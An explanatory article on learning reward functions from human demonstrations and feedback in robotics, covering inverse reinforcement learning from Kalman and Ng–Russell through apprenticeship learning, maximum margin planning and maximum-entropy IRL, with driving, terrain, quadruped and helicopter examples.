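# Learning reward functions from people in robotics, and how it led to reinforcement learning from human feedback

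## Why a robot's goal is hard to write as a reward

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a machine infers its goal from people instead of receiving it as a formula. People may show the machine what to do, score its attempts, correct them, or say which of two attempts they prefer. The field grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Textbooks on reinforcement learning mostly assume that someone has already written the rule for calculating the reward. That assumption is reasonable for a board game, where the rules determine who won, but it often fails for a robot moving among people. Starting around 2000, roboticists developed methods for learning the reward from people instead. Chatbot developers later adopted this approach as reinforcement learning from human feedback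 (RLHF). *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) notes that RLHF's optimisation methods come from control theory.

### A car on a motorway

Abbeel and Ng (2004) built a simple driving simulator for *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A car travels along a three-lane motorway at a constant 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The simulation runs at ten steps a second, and the controller has five actions: steer to the left, middle or right lane, or drive off the road along its left or right side. Because the car cannot brake, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid hitting another car.

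Researchers describe a situation like this as a Markov decision process. A state includes whatever matters for the next decision, such as which lane the car is in and where the other cars are. In each state the car takes an action, and the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the car got there. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action.

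A policy is the rule by which the controller chooses: for each state, a probability for each action. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the record of states and actions over one drive. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counted for less:

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away (ten seconds in this motorway example) counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all the traffic the car might meet.

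Engineers choose features, measured quantities φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on, and give each one a weight, rather than writing a separate reward for every arrangement of cars. Abbeel and Ng used fifteen features. Five were for the car's position across the road, and ten were for the distance to the nearest car in its lane, where a distance of zero means a collision. The reward is the weighted sum w₁φ₁(s) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(s). A policy's expected return is also a weighted sum, with the same weights applied to the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. These totals are called the policy's feature expectations, and two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return whatever the weights are.

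So the weights must express everything the designer cares about, and they are hard to interpret even when written out. One of the two authors drove the simulator for two minutes in a considerate style, avoiding collisions and favouring the right lane, and their algorithm produced weights to match. A collision got −0.077, the right lane +0.032 and the middle lane +0.008. One step of collision therefore lowers the reward about as much as spending three steps, or a third of a second, in the middle lane instead of the right. Despite this seemingly small penalty, the policy trained on the full set of weights hardly ever collided, presumably because a collision can last several steps and nine other features have their own weights.

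### When engineers write the numbers themselves

A good driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the kerb and far from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, and does not change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive and could list these aims, but they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They did not know how to trade the aims against each other, such as how many extra lane changes a metre of following distance is worth, and being good at driving does not seem to teach people this.

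In practice, engineers guess the weights, train a policy, watch it, and adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. Abbeel and Ng reported this from conversations with industry and from work on their own robots, and two later studies found the same. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. All eight teams that told the reviewers how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The samples are small and the two papers share some authors, but nobody seems to have reported the opposite.

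Tuning a reward by eye catches gross faults, but it also tempts designers to reward habits instead of results. Much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car arrives, which is known only at the end, and a learner that gets no signal for minutes learns slowly. So designers add hints, such as points for staying near the lane centre or a penalty for changing lanes. This practice is called reward shaping, and Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 publications. Some ways of adding hints provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that the reviewers studied most closely came with that guarantee.

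Jaritz and colleagues, whose work is among the 19, trained a car in a racing game with a reward that favoured the middle of the track. A fast racing line cuts across the corners, but the car kept to the centre, which the researchers gave as part of the reason it missed the best trajectories. More training would not have fixed this, because the reward favoured staying in the centre.

Worse errors in a reward can go unnoticed. Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary drives using the nine rewards for which they could calculate the returns: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. The drive that ended in a crash had the higher return under seven of the nine rewards.

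The other two failed a stricter test. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a parked car earns 0, a completed trip 10 and a crash −1,000. The penalty looks severe, but a policy that crashes once for every hundred completed trips breaks even with staying parked, and anything slightly safer beats it. Knox and colleagues worked out the break-even rate for each published reward. None demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American of 16 or 17, and the strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine was the racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

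Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low, because a beginner crashes constantly and may settle on not moving at all if every crash carries a realistic penalty. Knox and colleagues accept this danger but would start training with a small penalty and raise it to its realistic size as the driving improves. That seems better than keeping the penalty low permanently, which makes it part of the definition of the task. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still reports that the design stage gets too little attention and that there is no robust measure for comparing driving rewards.

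People also write faulty rewards for tasks much simpler than driving. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning to write a reward for an agent on a grid of at most six squares by six, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Fifty-three per cent wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one.

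One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for both. This is a defensible ranking of the situations, but when the rewards are added up over 200 steps, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking. That safely earns 0.3 a step, whereas a trip to the food risks several steps at −1 on the way back. Most participants (83 per cent) also set rewards by ranking situations, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. Nearly all were students working for an hour on one toy task, so the exact share of failures means little, but the result is still a bad sign for anyone who has to set fifteen weights.

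### Three obstacles

Sometimes a robot has no sensor that can measure its real goal. Abbeel and Ng note that the true reward in driving may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but hard in practice to model as a function of the states. Passenger comfort is a simpler example. If a reward measures progress but not comfort, it does not discourage violent acceleration. Designers usually reward something measurable that tends to accompany the real goal, and training then optimizes that substitute.

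In other cases every quantity can be measured, but combining them into one number is hard. For a self-driving car, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, the passenger's experience and the effects on people outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would weight these differently, and the right weights may vary by region.

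Sometimes a person can recognize good performance but cannot produce it. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform as well as the athlete but still gives useful feedback. Such a person can judge a robot's attempts but cannot demonstrate the task expertly.

Different kinds of help suit different obstacles. Demonstrations help when the difficulty is weighing competing aims, because a driver makes trade-offs that he or she could never state. When the robot has no sensor for something that matters, such as comfort, a person can judge it instead. The learned reward must still predict that judgement from what the robot observes, so more judgements will not help if nothing it observes correlates with comfort. A person who cannot perform the task can still judge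 the robot's attempts.

### What a person can supply

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sorts human input partly by how actively the person takes part and whether they judge one attempt or several. Four kinds of input recur in the robotics work.

| Input | What the person must be able to do | How much information it gives |
|---|---|---|
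| Demonstration | Perform the task well, with the robot's body or controls | Much: a chosen action in every state visited, but nothing direct about states the person never reached |
| Score | Watch one attempt and value it by a steady standard | Little if the answer is only "good" or "bad"; more if scores are numerical and frequent |
| Correction | See what is wrong and supply something better, during the attempt or afterwards | A middling amount: the original was worse, and here is a direction of improvement |
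| Comparison | Watch two attempts and pick the better | Little: at most one bit for each two-way choice |

In general, inputs that take less effort from the person convey less information. Scores fit this pattern least well. They are harder to give than they seem because they have no built-in reference point, so the person has to keep them consistent, whereas a comparison provides a reference. The length of the behavior being judged also matters. A two-minute drive on the simulated motorway has 1,200 steps, and a single judgment of the whole drive doesn't show which steps led to it. Judging each step would show this but would be tedious.

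Demonstrations are rich in information, but Kaufmann and colleagues describe three drawbacks. Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, it is hard for a learner to outperform its demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Researchers therefore often start from demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons.

### The inverse problem, from control theory to machine learning

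Control engineers had difficulty stating goals long before roboticists did. In optimal control, engineers start with a performance index, a quantity to minimise, and derive a control law (later called a policy) from it. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, instead started with a control law and sought all the performance indices for which it is optimal. His full analysis covered linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic performance indices.

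A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) tried the idea on people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They begin by complaining that engineers picked a performance index by "cut-and-try", a complaint that would also fit the driving papers of 2021. They quote colleagues who had admitted that "the real criterion of performance is judgment". Obermayer and Muckler proposed working backwards from a skilled human operator to the cost that the operator seems to minimise.

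In their simplest example, an operator steers a system to hold a deviation x at zero, using control effort u. Suppose the operator minimises the total over time of Qx² + u², where Q is the weight on squared deviation relative to squared effort. If the operator's response has measured strength K and quickness a, then Q = K(K + 2a). With K = 3 and a = 1, Q is 15, so this operator behaves as though squared deviation mattered fifteen times as much as squared effort.

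The method gave erratic results on published models of real operators. Some weights came out negative, which would mean the operators wanted more error. Obermayer and Muckler had little data, generally one subject per condition, and suspected that the assumed cost function had the wrong form or that the models left out signals the operators were using. They also recognised that every control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some cost function, so the result is meaningless unless the investigator first restricts which cost functions are allowed.

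Russell (1998) brought this question into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. It is now usually called inverse reinforcement learning, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated the problem for Markov decision processes, described the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and gave three algorithms for choosing among them. They hoped to use the method to teach a machine a skill from an expert's example and to find out what a natural system is optimising. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng saw that teaching a skill does not require recovering the expert's true reward, as long as the machine performs the task, such as driving,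 as well as the expert does.

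## Inferring a reward by matching an expert's behaviour

### Which rewards fit a policy

Suppose an engineer already has a complete policy, meaning the expert's action in every state, and wants to know which rewards would make it the best policy available. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell gave an exact answer for problems with finitely many states. Let V(s), the value of state s, be the expected return of a machine that starts in s and follows the expert's policy. A reward fits the expert if, for every state s and every alternative action a,

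Σ P(s′ | s, expert's action) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where both sums run over the possible next states s′. In words, the expert's action must lead on average to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to.

The lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh) prove this in a few lines. An action is worth the reward in the current state plus γ times the average value, V, of the next state. The reward in the current state is the same whatever the machine does there, so it drops out when actions are compared. V is a sum of rewards, weighted by how often and how soon the expert reaches each state. Each inequality is therefore linear in the unknown rewards.

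A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequalities, because every value is then zero and each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Every policy is optimal under this reward, including terrible ones. Excluding this reward still leaves many that pass. For example, suppose a robot is either in a corridor or at its charger, and at each step can stay or move to the other place. The expert goes to the charger and stays there. The inequalities then require only that the charger's reward be no lower than the corridor's. Rewards of 1 and 0 for the charger and corridor pass, as do 1 and −1, or −4 and −5.

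Ng and Russell broke the tie with a rule of thumb that favours the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from other policies. In each state they took the gap in value between the expert's action and the second-best one, and they maximised the sum of these gaps. Doubling every reward doubles the gaps, so the rewards need a ceiling. They also favoured small rewards by subtracting a penalty for size, as Martin explains in lecture slides on the method. The result is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. With a ceiling of 1 and a light penalty, it gives the charger +1 and the corridor −1. The −1 comes from the rule of thumb, since the expert never showed any dislike of the corridor.

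"Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents three algorithms for inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. The first two require the expert's full policy. One uses a table with a reward for each state, and the other builds the reward from features. The third needs only some recorded trajectories, which are usually all an engineer has in robotics.

Different rewards can make the expert's policy the only optimal one in the original task but lead to different behaviour in a new setting. For example, a driver who keeps to the right on an empty motorway may prefer the right lane itself or may want to be near the exit. If the exit closes, only a reward for being in the right lane would still keep the car there. Because demonstrations alone can't determine which reward is right, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*,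 propose a criterion for choosing an "average" policy to deploy in the new setting.

### Matching totals instead of recovering the reward

Abbeel and Ng showed how to find a policy that comes close to the expert's return without knowing the expert's reward. Write μ for a policy's feature expectations and μ_E for the expert's, which they estimated by averaging over the demonstrations. With reward weights w, a policy's expected return is w·μ, which differs from the expert's by w·(μ − μ_E). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that difference can't exceed the length of w times the distance between μ and μ_E. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so the length of w is also at most 1. A policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's therefore earns within ε of the expert's return. This bound holds for all permitted weights,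 so it holds for the expert's true weights even though they are unknown.

What remains is to find a policy with the right totals. Their algorithm does it by guessing weights over and over:

1. Start with any policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

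When the loop stops, no weights make the expert better than every policy on the list by more than ε. That holds for the true weights too, so at least one policy is nearly as good as the expert. The designer can look through the policies and pick one. With k features, the designer needs to look at no more than k + 1 policies, which would be 16 for the motorway. Alternatively, a program can blend the policies so that their combined totals come as close as possible to the expert's.

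Step 2 is the same calculation that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses to separate two groups of points. It needs a quadratic programming solver. Abbeel and Ng called this the max-margin version. Their projection version replaces the solver with simple geometry that is easy to follow by hand.

In an invented example, the two features are progress and crashes, and the expert's totals are (8, 1). The first policy's totals are (4, 5). The new weights are the expert's totals minus the policy's, (4, −4), and the gap is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.66.

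Reinforcement learning with these weights produces a policy that reaches (10, 2). It scores 4 × 10 − 4 × 2 = 32, where the expert scores 28. The algorithm now draws a straight line from (4, 5) to (10, 2) and finds the point on it nearest to the expert. The step from one policy to the other is (6, −3), and the nearest point lies a fraction

[(6, −3)·(4, −4)] / [(6, −3)·(6, −3)] = 36/45 = 0.8

of the way along, at (8.8, 2.6). A real machine can achieve those totals. Before each run it picks the second policy with probability 0.8 or the first with probability 0.2, and it keeps to its pick until the run ends. The new weights are (8, 1) − (8.8, 2.6) = (−0.8, −1.6), and the gap has fallen to 1.79.

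Progress now has a negative weight because the blend makes slightly more progress than the expert does, not because the expert dislikes progress. In the next round, if the car can stay parked, parking is the best policy for (−0.8, −1.6), because it collects (0, 0) and avoids both penalties. Blending in about 13 per cent of parking brings the totals to (7.6, 2.3) and the gap to 1.31, and the weight on progress turns positive again. At every stage, the weights show only how the blend's totals still differ from the expert's. The blend can also contain policies that nobody would want to run alone.

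Schapire and colleagues later removed the need for blending policies by writing the whole problem as a single linear program that returns one ordinary policy. In their experiments, this method ran up to a hundred times faster than earlier ones.

Abbeel and Ng proved that both of their versions stop after a number of rounds of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε)).

They also worked out how many demonstrations are enough to come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ:

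m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ).

Both formulas grow with the number of features but do not contain the number of states. This is their main attraction, since a motorway has far more arrangements of cars than it has features. The guarantee is very cautious, though. Abbeel and Ng used one demonstration in the motorway experiment, but with 15 features and γ = 0.99, the formula calls for about 19,000 to come within 10 of the expert's return with 95 per cent confidence. The highest possible return in that case is 100.

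### A grid and a motorway

The first test used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks. Each block had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward, and the learner wasn't told which ones did. Moves sent the agent in a random direction 30 per cent of the time. The expert followed the optimal policy. The projection version approached the expert's behaviour slightly faster than the max-margin version, and both came close within about 30 rounds.

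Abbeel and Ng also compared their algorithm with three learners that copy actions directly. One repeated the expert's action in any square where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single way of moving for each block, such as always making the expert's most common move there. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to expert performance after a few demonstrations. The first copying learner needed far more, and the other two never reached that level because a good route needs different moves within the same block. Direct copying has to cover 16,384 squares, while the algorithm has only 64 weights to learn. The algorithm did even better when told in advance which blocks carried rewards.

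It also had an advantage over the methods that copied the expert, because it could plan using a model of how moves work on the grid, including how often they fail. A robot that has to learn the effects of its actions would need more data than this test suggests.

The considerate two-minute motorway drive was one of five that Abbeel and Ng recorded, each in a different style. Some of the others were deliberately bad. For each style, they ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and then chose a policy by looking at the results. The shares below are fractions of driving time.

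| Style | Colliding: driver / learned | In right lane: driver / learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right | 0% / 0.01% | 60% / 60% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% / 13.3% | 47% / 58% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% / 0% | 71% / 74% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% / 5.7% | 29% / 27% | +0.108 |
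| Middle lane, ignoring all cars | 6.0% / 5.4% | 0% / 0% | +0.009 |

The match is good but not exact. The nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent only 32 per cent there. The weights mostly make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. For the driver who ignored other cars and crashed constantly without meaning to, the learned weight on collisions is close to zero, compared with 0.81 for the middle lane. Since no true reward existed, Abbeel and Ng could judge the policies only by these totals and by watching them. A person also picked the final policy from the 30 rounds by inspection.

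### Learning what terrain costs

An outdoor robot usually has one program that describes the ground and another that plans a route over it. The planner needs a cost for crossing each patch of ground, which has to be computed from descriptions such as slope, colour and vegetation. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) presented a method for learning how to compute this cost from example routes.

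Ratliff and colleagues needed the reward weights themselves, because a robot has to plan on maps it has never seen, with new starting points and destinations, and a policy that matches the expert on one map is of little use there. They required each example route to score better than every alternative on its map, by a margin that grows with how much the alternative differs from the example. They measured this difference roughly as the number of patches that the alternative crosses and the example doesn't. The margin rules out the all-zero reward, which scores all routes equally. Because teachers make mistakes, the method allows some violations but penalizes them.

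In each round, the planner searches for the best route under the current weights, with a bonus for departing from the teacher's route. The bonus makes matching the teacher harder than it would be in real use. If the planner's route differs from the teacher's, the weights shift towards the features along the teacher's route and away from those along the planner's. The search can use A*, a standard fast algorithm, so the method works on maps too large for a general-purpose solver.

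Ratliff and colleagues tried the method on a satellite image, from which they derived five colour classes and smoothed versions of them. With weights learned from one example route along a road, the planned routes kept to roads in another part of the image. Weights learned from one route through trees favoured tree cover. They also used laser measurements from a helicopter, and the routes planned from these mostly kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

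Two other approaches did worse on the laser data. A classifier that predicted the teacher's next step was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its routes were poor. Even at 85 per cent, it would get twenty steps in a row right only about 4 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. In the other approach, a trainer labelled regions as low, medium or high cost. The resulting cost maps looked right but gave clearly worse routes, even though the trainer knew the planner well and had already seen the maps that maximum margin planning produced. The costs learned from example routes were therefore more accurate than those an expert could state directly.

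These routes were all planned on maps, and no robot drove them. The method was later used to drive Crusher, a large off-road vehicle that can cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. According to the project page *Solving Real Problems on a Real System*, Crusher's developers collected example routes by remote control and used maximum margin planning to learn a cost map from overhead data. In *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008) reported more than 300 kilometres of autonomous driving with costs learned this way. They had extended the method to handle non-linear costs and imperfect examples.

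Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, applied the approach to data from Crusher's onboard sensors as well. They explain that tuning the costs by hand had become unpleasant because each patch of ground may have dozens of features, many with no obvious link to cost, such as a bluish colour, and because engineers must retune whenever someone changes the perception software. On Crusher, demonstrations set the whole function from terrain features to cost, while engineers still designed the features and the planner.

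### Legs and rotors

For some robots, even an expert can't demonstrate the whole task. LittleDog, a small four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, has 12 motorised joints, and choosing every foothold across rough terrain is hard for anyone. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion* (2007), Kolter, Abbeel and Ng split the task into a route for the body and a series of footsteps along it, then asked the expert for advice on each part separately.

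For the route, the expert drew one complete path. For the footsteps, the expert only had to spot a bad step and point to a better place for the foot. Each such correction means that the chosen foothold must have a higher reward than every other foothold within reach:

w·φ(chosen foothold) ≥ w·φ(any other) + 1 − slack,

where the slack allows for mistaken advice. Kolter and colleagues linked the two levels by setting the reward of a body position to the average reward of the footholds around it. The same weights therefore govern both levels, and advice about one improves the other.

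The training data consisted of one path and 20 footsteps on an easy board, and took about ten minutes to collect. The robot then had to cross that board and a much harder one.

| Advice used | Easy board | Hard board |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.0 s | 35.3 s |
| Footsteps only | 33.5 s | 45.7 s |
| Path only | fell | fell |
| None | 40.3 s | fell |

Path advice alone was worse than no advice on the easy board, which shows the risk of fitting many weights to one example. With footstep advice alone, the robot crossed the hard board by a very roundabout route. Kolter and colleagues had earlier spent several weeks tuning controllers by hand, but none did significantly better than the ten-minute learned controller. Two boards are a small test, but the comparison with weeks of skilled work is still good evidence for the method. The demonstrations set only the trade-offs between features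 such as slope, roughness and the stability of the three feet on the ground. Engineers wrote both planners and the hard rules, including a ban on the legs hitting obstacles.

The Stanford helicopters, probably the most spectacular robots in this line of work, are weaker evidence for learned rewards than their fame suggests. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) gave a model helicopter a reward with 24 features, covering errors in position and orientation, control inputs, and sudden changes in those inputs. They recorded a pilot's flights and ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on them, but the intermediate weights often produced policies that were unsafe to fly. The earlier example of the parked car may show why. The algorithm chooses intermediate weights to correct a blend of policies, and a helicopter has to fly each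 policy in the blend.

The researchers chose the weights themselves, using the algorithm's idea: they looked for the features on which the helicopter's flight differed most from the pilot's, and raised or lowered the weights on those features. For the flip, they spent about an hour picking weights that worked in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it never did when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty for sudden changes in the controls. The helicopter later flew flips, rolls and funnels (steeply tilted circles). In one funnel it held its position to within about 1.5 metres over twelve circuits, while expert pilots could hold position that well for one or two.

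In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) instead learned a target trajectory from the pilot, and the reward penalised departures from it. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept roughly the best five flights. Their algorithm treats each flight as a noisy, time-stretched copy of one intended flight. It aligns the copies in time and infers the intended flight, subject to the helicopter's dynamics. Simple averaging would fail because the pilot's pace varies slightly between flights, and the average of several possible flights may be physically impossible. The researchers could also add advice, such as that a flip should stay in one place.

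The researchers manually chose the penalty for leaving the target, and a fairly wide range of penalties worked. The target itself was harder to specify. They had repeatedly tried to write one by hand for the "tic-toc", in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum with its tail down. Every attempt failed, but the learned target worked on the first flight. During an airshow of many manoeuvres, the position error fell from 3.29 metres to 1.75, not because of the reward but because the researchers had used data from the helicopter's own flights to improve their model of its dynamics. The pilot agreed that the helicopter now flew better than the demonstrations.

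### Features and demonstrators

All of these systems depended on someone choosing the right features. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the features can't express part of the true reward, the policy's shortfall grows in proportion to the largest missing amount. This guarantee is useful only when the omissions are small. A separate feature for every pair of state and action could express any reward, but the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features, so this gives up the method's main advantage.

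Researchers soon tried to have the machine build its own features. MMPBoost, an extension of maximum margin planning, first learns a weighted sum of the given features and then trains classifiers on them to create new ones. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares a feature-building method with maximum margin planning and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on a simulated highway. The experiments use a lawful driver and an "outlaw", and test on a stretch of road absent from training. Later methods used neural networks for much of this work.

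The method is also limited by the demonstrator. A policy that matches the expert's totals earns about what the expert earns, so it can't do much worse or much better. The helicopter outperformed its pilot because the pilot's errors varied from flight to flight and largely cancelled out, which wouldn't have happened if the pilot had made the same mistake every time. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning addresses part of this problem by assuming that people choose better options more often but don't always choose the best.

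*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) returns to Ng and Russell's idea of describing every reward that fits the observed behaviour. The method uses several demonstrators of different ability, each with a declared limit on how far they may fall short of the best policy. Each limit gives a linear constraint, and a reward has to satisfy all of them, so the set of acceptable rewards can only shrink as more data comes in. Someone still has to set these limits, though, and a wrong one could exclude the true reward. When nobody can perform the task even roughly, people have to judge the robot's own attempts instead, for example by comparing two of them.

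## Allowing for human error: the exponential choice model

Matching an expert's feature totals does not determine how often a machine should take each path. Suppose a driver has three routes to work that differ only in having zero, one or two left turns, and records show an average of one left turn per trip. The driver could produce that average by always taking the one-turn route, by alternating between the other two, or by using all three equally. Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to prefer one of these habits over the others.

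In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues chose the distribution with the greatest entropy. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. When the average is one turn, the most even distribution gives each route a probability of one third. Any other choice would favour some routes without support from the data.

If the average were half a turn, the most even distribution would give the routes probabilities of about 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12. Each extra turn multiplies the probability by the same factor, 0.43. This pattern holds in general. Whatever the features, the distribution that matches their averages with the greatest entropy has the form

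P(path) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z,

where f(path) lists the feature totals along the path, w holds one weight per feature, and Z is the sum of exp(w·f) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity w·f is the path's reward. In the example, a left turn has a weight of log 0.43, or about −0.83.

Ziebart and colleagues started from a question about probabilities, and their answer also serves as a model of a person who makes mistakes. In this model, paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability falls exponentially as its reward drops, but never to zero. Maximum margin planning works less well when people are inconsistent, because often no reward function makes their routes clearly better than every alternative.

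### Fitting the weights

The best weights are those that make the recorded paths most probable. To find them, a program repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction of the gradient,

(expert's average feature counts) − (model's expected feature counts).

In the example with half a turn per trip, a program that starts with a weight of zero predicts one turn on average. The gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the weight on left turns goes down. The program stops when the predicted and observed counts agree. If actions have predictable results, the likelihood has a single peak, so the program cannot get stuck on a worse answer.

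The feature counts match at the peak, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies here. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey pointed this out in a two-page abstract with the same title.

Calculating the model's expected counts is the hard part, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Twenty junctions with two exits each allow more than a million paths. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every path by making two passes over the map.

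1. In the backward pass, the program gives the destination a value of 1 and works back from there. Each road segment's value is exp(its reward) times the sum of the values of the segments that can follow it. This value adds up the exponentiated rewards of every way of finishing the trip from that segment.
2. At each junction, the probability of taking an exit is that exit's share of the total value of all the exits.
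3. In the forward pass, the program puts a probability of 1 on the starting point and passes it along the roads according to these shares. Adding up what reaches each segment gives the expected number of visits.
4. Multiplying the visits by each segment's features gives the expected feature counts.

The formula is exact only when actions have predictable results. When they don't, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the formula by the transition probabilities, assuming that chance has little effect on how people behave. This assumption is reasonable for choosing routes on a road map, but less so for gambling.

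### Whole paths or single decisions

A year earlier, Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had applied an exponential to each action separately:

P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(αQ(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. Their main aim was to stop pretending that the data single out one reward. They began with a prior, a probability for every possible reward function before seeing any behaviour, and used Bayes' rule to update it:

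P(reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward) × P(reward).

The prior lets an engineer state what kind of reward is plausible. If most states probably don't matter, a prior concentrated near zero makes sense. If the task has a goal, a better prior allows for a few high values among many low ones. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their method. Given an expert's complete and optimal policy, the algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a prior that favours small values.

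A robot that is unsure of the reward still has to act. Ramachandran and Amir showed that it should average the possible reward functions, weighted by their probability, and follow the best policy for that average, because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards. Their program estimates the average with a random walk through the space of reward functions that spends more time where the probability is higher. In simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect experts, the program came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm and produced better policies.

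Ziebart and colleagues used a small map to explain their objection to modelling single actions. Three equally good paths lead from A to B. At A, the driver either takes path 3 or joins a road that later splits into paths 1 and 2. The action model splits the probability evenly at each fork, so path 3 gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third. In the action model, the best route may not be the most likely one if it passes through many forks, and the probabilities change when the driver makes the return trip.

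They tested both models on GPS data they had collected over twelve weeks from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Their map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. They matched the GPS data to the map and split it into about 13,000 trips, then discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and 7,403 for testing. Twenty-two features described each route, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

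Given the start and end of a test trip, each model had to predict the route.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action model, cheapest route under its learned costs | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

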